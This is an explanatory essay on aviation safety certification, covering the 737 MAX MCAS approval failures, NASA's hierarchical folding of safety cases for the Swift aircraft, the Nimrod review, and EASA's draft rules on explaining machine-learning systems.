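Boeing left the safety assessment unchanged because its engineers had decided that high speed was the critical case, so extending MCAS to low speeds could not make the result worse. They used similar reasoning in an analysis of combined failures, which considered only the worst case for the sensors, with one dead and the other giving false readings. They had already rated that case catastrophic, so they saw no need to redo the analysis when Boeing added MCAS. This reasoning overlooks how often each failure happens. Two sensors seldom fail together, but MCAS made a fault in one sensor dangerous, and one-sensor faults were fairly common. The House Committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since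 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

About three hours after the meeting on 30 March, Boeing's chief technical pilot emailed the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and training material. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it when he sent the email, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

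### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. The FAA delegated work to Boeing through an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which Boeing employees approved documents and made findings on the FAA's behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted about 1,500 people in the Boeing ODA. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme.

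The FAA first delegated about 40 per cent of the 737 MAX certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. It had intended to retain approval of the two safety analyses most important to MCAS, those for the stabiliser and the flight control computer. In December 2016 it accepted the stabiliser analysis and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a revision of the flight control computer analysis because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

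Most aviation authorities practise delegation, and the review team thought that even extensive delegation need not reduce safety if the regulator stays involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposals independently. The team also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work, and internal procedures that discouraged them from taking questions directly to the agency.

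In December 2015 one of these employees, an engineer, asked colleagues whether the design was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" (AOA is angle of attack) or whether something checked the reading. In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS was undoing his trim inputs, and the same engineer recommended a closer look. Colleagues concluded that pilots could cope and that no redesign was necessary. Neither Boeing nor its representative reported these concerns to the FAA, because no rule specifically required them to.

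### What each reviewer had

| Reader | Decision | Available description | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing engineers | Is the design safe? | Requirements, internal memos, simulator and flight-test results | A safety analysis of MCAS as one complete function |
| Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Do the documents show compliance? | The safety analyses, divided among several documents | The same complete analysis |
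| FAA certification specialists | Does the aircraft meet the rules? | Revised 737 NG documents and a summary of the hazard assessment | A clear account of sensor inputs and limits, and the assumptions behind the hazard ratings |
| FAA pilot-training reviewers | How much new training do pilots need? | A list of cockpit changes and a draft manual | Enough about MCAS to judge its failures |
| Foreign authorities | Can we accept the FAA's approval? | Boeing's briefings, which staff planned to word so that MCAS was an addition to an older function | The analysis of combined failures, which the European agency had wanted as certification evidence |
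| Airlines and pilots | How do we fly it, and what if something fails? | Manuals and a short course without simulator sessions | An explanation of MCAS in the manual |

Like MCAS, the older Speed Trim function moves the stabiliser automatically. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees recorded a concern that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS only within the company and describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA approved the plan. A database entry about the meeting lists cost as a motive, since every new term required changes to manuals and training.

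Boeing disputes that this amounted to concealment. It told the House Committee that its staff had repeatedly mentioned MCAS by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had described it as new. It also said it had reported the extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version in test flights. The committee accepts that Boeing provided information about MCAS and that "addition to Speed Trim" was technically accurate, but objects that this description made an unfamiliar function look familiar.

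Calling MCAS "an addition to Speed Trim" shows the problem with choosing a level of abstraction. The description is true, but it only identifies the system the software belongs to. It omits facts a safety reviewer needed: the single sensor, the faster movement and the repeated activation. Boeing chose the wording and had a commercial reason to prefer it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with one another. It believes that specialists who knew the details would probably have asked for an issue paper, a formal document for settling how an unusual feature can meet the rules. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 issue papers for the 737 MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS.

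Knowledge of MCAS was scattered inside Boeing too. The chief project engineer approved it without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. When an engineer asked in June 2016 what would happen with a faulty sensor, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Each reader can therefore have a description that seems adequate for their decision while nobody has a correct account of the whole function. Trace links alone would not have fixed this, because they connect existing documents, and no one had written an analysis that combined the information.

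### The four-second pilot

The safety analysis depended on how fast a pilot would respond. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three more before the pilot acts. Boeing used this four-second total as a design assumption. In that time MCAS would move the stabiliser by about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot should be able to overcome. If the pilot took ten seconds, MCAS would move it the full 2.5 degrees.

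The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked for studies supporting the FAA's figures for pilot response times and found none. The three-second figure dates back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer times, even for events the pilots expected. Test pilots are also unusual subjects, because they know which fault is coming and how to respond.

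In a 2012 simulator session, one Boeing test pilot dealt with an unwanted MCAS activation in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer who wrote up the session asked whether to assume that some pilots would be too slow and raise the hazard rating. One slow response is little evidence of how often airline pilots would be slow, but it shows that four seconds was not a safe upper limit. Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 and, according to the House Committee, never gave it to the FAA.

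The rating stayed at "hazardous", so the target was 10⁻⁷ failures per flight hour. Boeing multiplied MCAS's failure rate by a probability of 10⁻³ that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope. By that calculation, MCAS could fail 10⁻⁴ times per hour, or once in 10,000 hours, and still meet the target. The review team objected that the 10⁻³ came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not a standard input to a safety calculation.

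Boeing also reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would fully correct the trim each time. If a crew only partly corrects the trim, each new activation starts from a worse position. When the committee asked about this, Boeing replied that its experts and pilots had considered repeated activation caused by a faulty sensor and judged that crews could manage it with "well-understood piloting techniques".

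The real flights were more confusing than the simulator sessions because the same bad sensor also triggered a stall warning and false speed and altitude readings. The US National Transportation Safety Board, whose findings the committee quotes, concluded that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all of these together. The board compared the two accident flights with an earlier Lion Air flight on which MCAS had activated but the crew landed safely. The pilots responded differently on each flight, and never as Boeing had assumed.

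### Compliance without safety

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed its own work on MCAS. A February 2019 draft, never finalised, found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no "noncompliances". The review also concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the full system from the safety assessment alone.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that this process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The report also found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first accident.

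The House Committee said that two crashes of a compliant aircraft within five months showed that the regulatory system was broken. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that Republicans on the committee called the committee's report "partisan". The harshest judgements about motive come from the majority staff alone, but the technical criticism doesn't depend on them, because the international review team had made most of it a year earlier. That team was more cautious about saying the aircraft complied, and asked the FAA to re-examine whether it met several rules, including those on stall tests and the contents of the flight manual.

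The FAA agreed to all 14 recommendations from the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. In its reply, quoted in Aviacionaldia's *New report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of 737 MAX* (2021), the agency said it had already made "substantial progress" on reforms. The office still doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably identify future high-risk problems among Boeing's delegated staff.

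### What changed

The first changes were to the aircraft. In its review of the proposed fixes, the FAA (2021) listed reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second. The revised software compares readings from both sensors and activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. It also leaves the pilot enough elevator control to counter MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground.

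Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions correspond closely to the failures over MCAS:

- **Disclosure.** A manufacturer must give the FAA the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew.
- **Delegation.** The FAA must review and validate the human-factors assumptions behind a critical design feature before it delegates findings about it. It must also approve the individual employees who act for it.
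- **Safety assessments.** The Act told the FAA to write rules requiring an assessment of each significant change to an existing model, with realistic pilot response times. The manufacturer would have to update the assessment after later significant changes and give the FAA the underlying data and assumptions.

The FAA took longer to revise its general rule on system safety. In 2001 an advisory group recommended a revision, and in 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review urged the FAA to hurry, complaining that applicants could still use "geriatric guidance". The revised rule took effect in September 2024, together with the guidance in AC 25.1309-1B. The rule requires that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and not result from any single failure.

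Manufacturers applying to certify a new airliner in 2026 must meet this rule. Certification is more complicated for a new version of an old model, such as the 737 MAX, because the FAA can grant exceptions that let some changed parts meet older standards.

The ban on single failures applies only to failures that the applicant has rated catastrophic. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as hazardous because it expected pilots to react in time, so the same rating would have allowed the single sensor under the new rule. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on whether anyone tests the assumptions about pilots. According to the FAA's response (2022), a special committee of the Transportation Department also wanted the agency and industry to review the basic ideas behind their assessments of human performance and error, and to consider including skill-related errors.

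## A safety case that opens at several levels of detail: NASA's Swift aircraft

The 737 MAX's reviewers worked from separate descriptions of MCAS, and nobody had one that covered the whole function. An applicant could instead keep one complete argument and let each reader see as much of its detail as their decision requires. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center built AdvoCATE, a tool for doing this, and tried it on a safety case for the Swift, an unmanned aircraft the centre was developing.

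Such a tool is useful because safety cases are long and have been getting longer. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Development*, attribute the growth to more tightly integrated systems and stricter certification standards. Denney and Whiteside (2012), in *Hierarchical Safety Cases*, put a typical case for a medium-sized North Sea production platform at 490 to 660 pages.

### 533 nodes, two hazards

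The Swift argument starts with the claim that the whole system is safe and divides it into claims about the aircraft, the ground stations, the communication links and the interactions between them. It follows one path down to the autopilot code that sets the ailerons, the hinged wing panels that roll the aircraft. Engineers wrote the upper part of the argument by hand, and a verification program called AutoCert generated the lower part from its proofs about the code.

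*AdvoCATE*, by Denney, Pai and Pohl, counts 533 nodes in this argument: 220 goals, 107 strategies, 65 pieces of evidence, 133 context notes, five assumptions and three justifications. The argument is far from finished, since 63 of the goals are still undeveloped.

In an earlier report, *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases* (2011), the same three researchers, Denney, Pai and Pohl, explain that they left most hazards out because they wanted to demonstrate one complete path from the aircraft to its code. Their figures show how easily a summary can mislead. One measure put the coverage of hazards at 74 per cent, because 151 of the 204 claims about hazards had a finished argument. But those 151 claims dealt with only two of the 14 failure hazards on the team's list, or 14 per cent. The researchers point this out and think a reader needs both numbers.

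### What a reader may fold

Denney and Whiteside's method folds part of a diagram into a single node, much as a computer user collapses a folder. They and Ganesh Pai published it in a 2013 conference paper, also called *Hierarchical Safety Cases*. In 2015 the three published a fuller mathematical treatment, *Formal Foundations for Hierarchical Safety Cases*.

Folding has to respect the grammar of the diagram. In their version of Goal Structuring Notation, a goal rests on strategies or evidence, and a strategy leads to further goals. A folded node must fit into this pattern just as an ordinary node would, which allows three kinds:

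- A folded strategy begins with a strategy and can stand for a whole chain of reasoning. Any node that hangs directly below it must be a goal.
- Folded evidence begins with a strategy or a piece of evidence. Nothing hangs below it, and every branch inside it must already end in evidence.
- A folded goal begins with a goal. Any node that hangs directly below it must be a strategy or a piece of evidence.

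The nodes inside a fold must also form one connected piece with a single starting point. Two folds may be separate or nested, but they may not partly overlap. Context notes, assumptions and justifications go into the fold with the nodes they belong to. If anything inside is unfinished, the folded node carries the diamond that marks unfinished work.

The 2015 paper proves that a permitted fold can be of only one kind, that folding never changes the underlying argument, and that unfolding everything gives back a well-formed ordinary diagram. These proofs guard against a faulty tool that drops or rewires nodes. They don't cover the fold's label, which a person writes. A well-formed fold could therefore have a misleading label, such as "Addition to Speed Trim", Boeing's description of MCAS.

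### Ten nodes folded to three

The argument below is invented, although the wind-tunnel data and the designers' review have counterparts in the Swift case.

| Node | Text | Supports | Short view |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1, goal | The aircraft will not pitch nose-down unexpectedly while landing | | Visible |
| S1, strategy | Argue over each possible cause | G1 | Folded |
| A1, assumption | The only causes are a wrong airspeed reading and a wrong autopilot command | Attached to S1 | Folded |
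| G2, goal | The airspeed probe reads correctly | S1 | Folded |
| E1, evidence | Wind-tunnel calibration data | G2 | Folded |
| G3, goal | The autopilot computes the right command | S1 | Folded |
| S2, strategy | Argue over the formula and the code | G3 | Folded |
| G4, goal | The formula is right | S2 | Folded |
| E2, evidence | Review by the aircraft's designers | G4 | Folded |
| G5, goal | The code implements the formula | S2 | Visible, unfinished |

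The author folds the eight nodes from S1 to E2 into one, labelled "Argue from the probe and the autopilot". The short view shows only G1, the folded strategy and G5. The fold is allowed because it begins with a strategy and the only node directly below it is a goal. The folded node can't be evidence, because the argument still depends on G5. The author also couldn't add a second fold around just S2 and G5, since it would partly overlap the first.

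A manager can see from the short view that the remaining job is to check the code. An assessor who read only this view would miss assumption A1, which leaves out other possible causes such as a gust or a jammed elevator. The short view also does not show that the case for the formula is based on people's judgement and the case for the probe on measurements.

The assessor opens the fold to find these things. The eight nodes reappear inside a border, and any smaller folds among them stay open or closed as the last reader left them. The assessor can open one branch and leave another closed, and Denney and colleagues prove that every such combination of open and closed folds is a well-formed argument.

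Denney and Whiteside deliberately hid the assumptions because they thought that notes left outside the folds would clutter the diagram. They suggested that a later version might offer the choice of showing them. The Swift case's 133 context notes could well clutter the diagram, but it has only five assumptions, so a tool for regulators could show all five at every level of detail.

### How much shorter the argument gets

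The best measurement comes from another NASA argument, about a ground-based radar system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid other traffic. Denney and colleagues folded one part of it from 45 nodes to six. The six are the main claim, a strategy, two context notes and two folded goals, one about procedures and one about equipment. A reader has to open a fold to learn that the argument assumes the radar reliably detects and tracks intruding aircraft.

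Denney and Whiteside show the effect of folding on the Swift safety case in a picture but give no node count. When only the top level is open, four folded nodes stand for the arguments about individual systems. The memorandum classes these nodes as folded evidence, which its rule reserves for finished arguments, yet the published counts include 63 unfinished goals. The documents may describe different versions of the case, and a regulator would have to ask whether they do.

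Denney, Pai and Whiteside accept that someone must still review the entire case, so folding it mainly helps readers find their way around and decide where to look first.

### Modules, queries and reports

Authors can also split an argument into modules, sections that separate teams write and revise. The radar argument has modules for detecting traffic, avoiding it, equipment reliability, the radar system's own hazards and the phases of flight. A module that relies on a claim in another contains a pointer to that claim. A fold, by contrast, encloses nodes without moving them. Modules are most useful for dividing up the work and limiting the effects of a change. They can also restrict who sees what. Slides on modular safety cases from IET, a British engineering institution, list managing "need to know" among the aims.

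A reviewer can use a query to extract a view of the safety case. Nodes carry tags, such as the hazard or regulation that a goal concerns, and the reviewer asks for all nodes with a certain tag. Denney and Pai (2022), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, demonstrate this on the part of the Swift case that deals with unexpected nose-down pitching during descent and landing. They asked for every goal with a regulation tag and everything beneath it. AdvoCATE returned two small pieces of argument, one about the rate of descent and one about approach speed, and showed that neither was fully supported yet. When they specified the American rule on approach speeds, only the second piece remained.

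The two pieces looked unconnected because the query had left out the nodes that connected them. AdvoCATE can mark such gaps with the number of hidden nodes, but the user decides whether to display these markers, so a regulator should insist on seeing them.

A bigger weakness is that a query finds only what someone has tagged. If an author forgets to tag a goal, the view omits it without warning. A reviewer can therefore learn from a query that a regulation has been addressed badly, as happened here, but can't conclude from an empty result that nothing in the case concerns that regulation.

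An assessor can also use AdvoCATE to check that the whole diagram follows certain rules, for instance that every claim eventually leads to evidence, or that claims of a certain type have at least two independent forms of support. These checks catch gaps that are tedious to find by eye, but they don't show whether a test report supports the claim above it.

Many readers will see only a report, not the diagram. British defence practice distinguishes the full safety case from the safety case report, a shorter document that summarises it. Denney and Pai describe a prototype that generates such reports from a template containing standard text and queries. AdvoCATE can also turn the argument into continuous prose, a spreadsheet or a list of unfinished goals. A generated report is easier to keep up to date than one written by hand, but the template's designer still decides what to leave out.

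### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, had recently prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence and should have found this danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He found that BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", and had given the ministry the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The people involved generally assumed that an aircraft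 with more than 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the case as paperwork.

Folding might have helped with the unfinished hazards. Under the NASA rules, every fold that contains an unfinished node is also marked unfinished, so even a manager who looked only at the top level would have seen that work remained. But a diagram cannot ensure that an adviser reads the evidence before approving it.

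Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be succinct, easy to understand and written by people who knew the aircraft. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", to shift attention from proving safety to managing risk. Tim Kelly of the University of York, one of the developers of the notation that NASA used, had already complained in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008) about cases that sat unread on shelves. He also warned that impressive diagrams could distract people from weak arguments. A tidy six-node summary could do the same.

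### Arguing that the system is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, the safety researcher whom Ontario Hydro hired during the Darlington dispute, made a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. She wants analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do when they draw a fault tree.

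Folding can also introduce this bias, because the author chooses what to hide. In one part of the Swift case, Denney and Whiteside folded away two goals that the developer considered unimportant: that the autopilot software starts with its values properly set, and that the waypoints on the aircraft's route are properly defined. Both may have been easy to establish, but wrong starting values are a familiar kind of software fault, and a sceptical reviewer might have checked those goals first.

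The usual answer to Leveson is that reviewers should record their doubts and authors should resolve them in the argument. Denney and Pai build both tasks into their method. Analysts look for faulty reasoning, missing knowledge, evidence against the claims, and "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt that the argument holds. Authors then add the contrary evidence to the case and deal with each defeater.

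In the invented example, a reviewer might object to A1 because a gust could push the nose down. The author could add a goal about gusts, supported by evidence from flight tests, or restrict landings to calm weather. The real Swift argument does something similar to the latter by assuming that the aircraft won't attempt automated landings in a crosswind. Either way, the final case would contain an answer that the next reviewer can check.

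Denney and Pai noted that authors might need to extend the notation to record doubts, and the 2021 edition of the notation's standard added symbols for challenges to an argument. This answers Leveson well as long as someone independent raises the doubts, since authors won't record a weakness they don't see. The short view also needs to show unresolved doubts. Denney and Whiteside's rule passes the unfinished mark up to a folded node. The rule is one instance of a general scheme for properties of nodes, so a tool could pass up a warning about an unresolved doubt in the same way.

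### Whether reviewers do better

Denney and colleagues believe that a folded argument may be easier to understand during review, but they report no trial with readers, so their NASA work doesn't show whether folding improves a reviewer's judgement. Their evidence is a set of proofs and a smaller node count. A shorter diagram could help reviewers spot flaws, but it could also just lead them to accept the argument sooner.

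Evidence about structured safety arguments in general is also thin. In *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) surveyed more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and set out the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits. Interviews can establish what practitioners find useful, but a controlled experiment would better show how the form of an argument affects reviewers' judgement. Researchers could plant known errors in a safety case, give some reviewers the full diagram, some the folded diagram and some the same argument in prose, and count the errors each group finds.

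Researchers have begun testing language models on the same tasks. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to fill in standard argument templates for particular systems. The models could produce arguments that followed the templates, but they mishandled some relationships between nodes and did worse than human experts. Both models are old, so the study is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

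Models may be more useful as critics, because a wrong suggestion wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and a right one may expose a gap. Gohar and colleagues (2024), in *CoDefeater*, asked models for reasons to doubt the claims in two safety cases. The models gave some reasons that experts had already identified and some plausible new ones. This addresses part of Leveson's objection, since the criticism doesn't come from someone who has spent months defending the design. Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had models review arguments written in the notation NASA used, and concluded that people still needed to refine the reviews.

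Lee and colleagues propose tools that would make the safety case a record shared by several organisations. A "builder" would help developers update the case after each round of design or testing. A "validator" would help regulators or accredited third parties check that it is complete, consistent and backed by authentic evidence. A "registry" would keep the approved versions for auditors. Frequent updates would keep the case closer to the system it describes, but they would also give reviewers more to read. The Nimrod's adviser approved a safety case without reading the reports the adviser already had.

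## The European aviation agency's proposed rules on explaining machine learning

When authors fold a NASA safety case, they decide how much detail readers see first. No regulator has set rules for that choice, but EASA, the European aviation agency, has come closest. Under its draft guidance on machine learning, applicants should choose a "level of abstraction" for the explanations that a learned system gives its users, and the guidance lists what should influence the choice. It is not yet binding, and it does not specify how applicants should show that an explanation is true.

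### From concept paper to regulation

EASA publishes concept papers on AI to tell applicants what it expects to require once it has written the rules. Issue 02 appeared in March 2024. EASA calls its contents a first set of usable objectives and warns that following them doesn't guarantee approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA can still apply the objectives to a real project by using them in special conditions and certification review items, which are formal documents about how a particular design will meet the rules.

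The papers sort AI systems by how much they do without a person:

| Level | What the AI may do | The person's part | First covered in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supply information or advice | Makes the decisions | First concept paper (2021) |
| 2 | Decide and act automatically | Oversees the system | Issue 02 (2024) |
| 3 | Run an operation | Intervenes little or not at all in real time | Proposed Issue 03 (2026) |

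In November 2025, EASA began turning this guidance into regulation with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. It proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2 in every branch of aviation. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised learning, which fits a model to labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data. It leaves reinforcement learning for later.

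The proposal builds on Issue 02, so the biggest change is in legal status. Slides that EASA presented in November 2025 show that the agency also moved over-reliance on AI from the ethics objectives to human factors, and a point about people's interaction with AI to explainability. This puts both subjects closer to the design of the cockpit display, where engineers can address them.

EASA published proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from an explicit store of rules and facts) and Level 3 (EASA, 2026), which makes the concept paper wider in scope than the proposed regulation. Reinforcement learning matters for control software because engineers often train controllers by trial and error in a simulator. Such a controller generates its own training data as it learns,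 so a reviewer has no fixed set of labelled examples to inspect and has to examine the simulator and the scoring rule instead.

EASA says that the user of a Level 3 system may be at a distance, or not present during the operation. An explanation on a cockpit screen is then no use to the user, and the only remaining readers are the people who build, approve and investigate the system.

None of this yet specifies what an aircraft designer has to submit. A second proposal has to connect the general specifications to the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that EASA had promised the second proposal for 2026, but on 10 September 2026 *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*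 (Ryan, 2026) still described it as forthcoming. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft

EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and transparency. The transparency article requires that organisations using these systems be able to interpret their output and use it appropriately.

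These requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take them into account when it makes rules under the EU's main aviation regulation. Aircraft makers will therefore encounter them as aviation rules, and aviation authorities will still decide on approval.

In July 2026 the EU amended both laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the aviation part as a technical correction that extends the Commission's duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. The same law delayed the high-risk requirements for stand-alone AI systems until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Legislators wanted technical standards to be ready first. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) had reported delays to those standards and to the naming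 of national authorities. The industry standard that EASA needs to support its own rules is also late.

### Learning assurance

Most of the evidence EASA wants about a learned system comes from learning assurance rather than explanation. Learning assurance is planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the trained model meets its requirements, generalises (works on cases it was not trained on) and is robust to small disturbances.

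For example, a hypothetical runway alert could use a neural network to predict where an approaching aircraft will stop, based on its speed, height and weight, the wind, the runway's condition and the airport's elevation. If that point is beyond the end of the runway, the system would tell the pilots to go around (abandon the landing and climb away). The example is close to real projects. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway-overrun alerting as a likely first use of AI under EASA's approach, followed by detection of other aircraft.

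Engineers usually draw the development of conventional software as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to code, and the right side runs back up through tests at each level. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which turns the drawing into a W. For the runway alert, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The team writes requirements for the learned part. *Predict the stopping point to within 100 metres on at least 99.9 per cent of landings.*
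2. It collects recorded landings, checks that they are accurate and cover the intended conditions, and divides them into separate sets for training, tuning and testing.
3. It trains the network and records the settings, so that a reviewer can find out how this version came about.
4. It checks the trained network against the requirements, using the landings it kept back for testing.
5. It converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
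6. It checks the converted network, and then the whole alerting system, against the original requirements.

The tests in step 4 can't catch errors caused by slight numerical differences between training computers and airborne ones. Suppose the runway ends at 2,000 metres and the trained network predicts a stopping point of 2,003 metres, which triggers an alert. After conversion, the network might predict 1,998 metres and trigger no alert. EASA therefore wants the applicant to document any such change and show that it does not degrade the network's behaviour. Likewise, if engineers derive an explanation from the network on the training computer, they have to check that it also holds for the airborne version.

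EASA also wants a bound on how badly the network might perform on new cases. If the team tests it on 10,000 independent landings and finds no error over 100 metres, the arithmetic that British nuclear inspectors use for reactor software gives 99 per cent confidence that the true rate of such errors is below about 4.6 in 10,000, which would satisfy the 99.9 per cent requirement. Mathematicians can also derive bounds from a model's complexity, but for large neural networks these are often too loose to be useful. EASA sponsored a research project, MLEAP, partly to find practical ways to meet this objective.

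Learning assurance makes up for some of the traceability that a neural network lacks. Its records let a reviewer trace a version of the network back to its data and training settings, and find a batch of landings with wrong labels. But the records don't link particular weights to particular requirements, and a reviewer needs other evidence to determine what the network learned.

### The operational design domain

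The test result above applies only to landings like those tested. The applicant must therefore declare an operational design domain, the conditions in which the learned component is meant to work. EASA distinguishes this from the operational domain of the whole system. For the runway alert, the operational domain might be "airliners landing on paved runways in Europe". The operational design domain would consist of corresponding limits on the network's inputs, such as approach speeds from 110 to 170 knots and tailwinds up to 15 knots.

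Besides listing the range of each input, the applicant has to look for combinations of permitted values that are missing or rare in the data. For example, the data might include many landings with a strong tailwind and many on wet runways but almost none with both. The network's output would then be unreliable for that combination, even though each input is within its range. The applicant has to either collect more data or exclude the combination.

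In service, the system also has to monitor whether its inputs stay inside the domain. If the tailwind rises to 20 knots, the system could show the crew that the alert is unavailable. This simple explanation may be the most useful one a pilot can get, because it shows when to ignore the system.

The domain gives a reviewer specific conditions to check, but it depends on the team knowing which conditions matter. If nobody thought of slush, the domain may not include it, and the network would treat a slushy runway as wet. The Goal Structuring Notation example had the same weakness because it relied on the assumption that the list of hazards was complete.

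### Four audiences

EASA defines explainability as a capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate ...", about how an AI application produces its results. The appropriate detail and timing depend on who receives the information, and EASA distinguishes four groups: developers, certifiers, safety investigators and end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

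Developers, certifiers and investigators get what Issue 02 calls development and post-operations explainability. Developers need to find out why the network makes mistakes, and certifiers need to judge the evidence for approval. Investigators need to reconstruct events, so the system must record enough data for that. End users get operational explainability, which has to help them decide what to do while the system is running.

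Suggested methods include choosing a model that people can interpret, drawing heatmaps that mark the parts of an image that most affected an output, and extracting rules from a trained network. Where these don't fully explain a model's logic, Bezzecchi and colleagues say, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. EASA noted in Issue 02 that aviation's high safety standards were pushing certain companies towards knowledge-based AI, an older technique that works from explicit rules.

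### The objectives on explanation

Issue 02 numbers its objectives. Six of those on explanation bear most directly on how much detail to give:

| Objective | What the applicant should do | In the runway example |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people other than end users who need explanations, with their roles and expertise | Network engineers, EASA's specialists, accident investigators |
| EXP-02 | Work out what each of them needs | An investigator may need to know why the alert stayed silent |
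| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that meet those needs | A ranking of inputs for the network as a whole, and one for any single prediction |
| EXP-13 | Set the level of abstraction for end users | "Too fast", and not a list of input values |
| EXP-14 | Where the system can be customised, let end users adjust that level | Crews can ask for figures when time allows |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid | Show that speed really was the reason for the alert |

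EXP-13 comes closest to a rule about abstraction. It doesn't prescribe a level. The applicant has to choose one, taking into account the task, the situation, the user's expertise and how much people generally trust the system. The runway alert could offer several:

- "Go around."
- "Go around: too fast."
- "Go around: 15 knots fast, runway wet, stopping point 150 metres past the end."
- A chart showing how much each input moved the prediction.

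A pilot 50 feet above the runway has time for the first or second form of explanation. The third would help in the discussion after the flight, when the crew want to know how close they came. The chart suits an engineer. Under EXP-14, if the system has settings for this, a crew could select the third form early in the approach and a shorter one later.

Trust is the most questionable of the four factors. People who trust a system will probably accept a shorter explanation than people who doubt it, but their trust is a poor guide to how much a designer should show them. Users who trust a system too much are the most likely to miss its errors, and a shorter explanation gives them less chance of noticing. EASA (2026) itself warns, in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, that people may over-trust or under-trust AI output. A designer could reasonably do the opposite of what EXP-13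 seems to suggest and show a little more detail to crews who have stopped checking.

EASA sets no comparable objective for certifiers. It assumes that they, like developers, want full technical detail. This assumption seems natural, since an approving authority shouldn't have to settle for a summary. Full detail would also be sufficient for conventional code, which has trace links.

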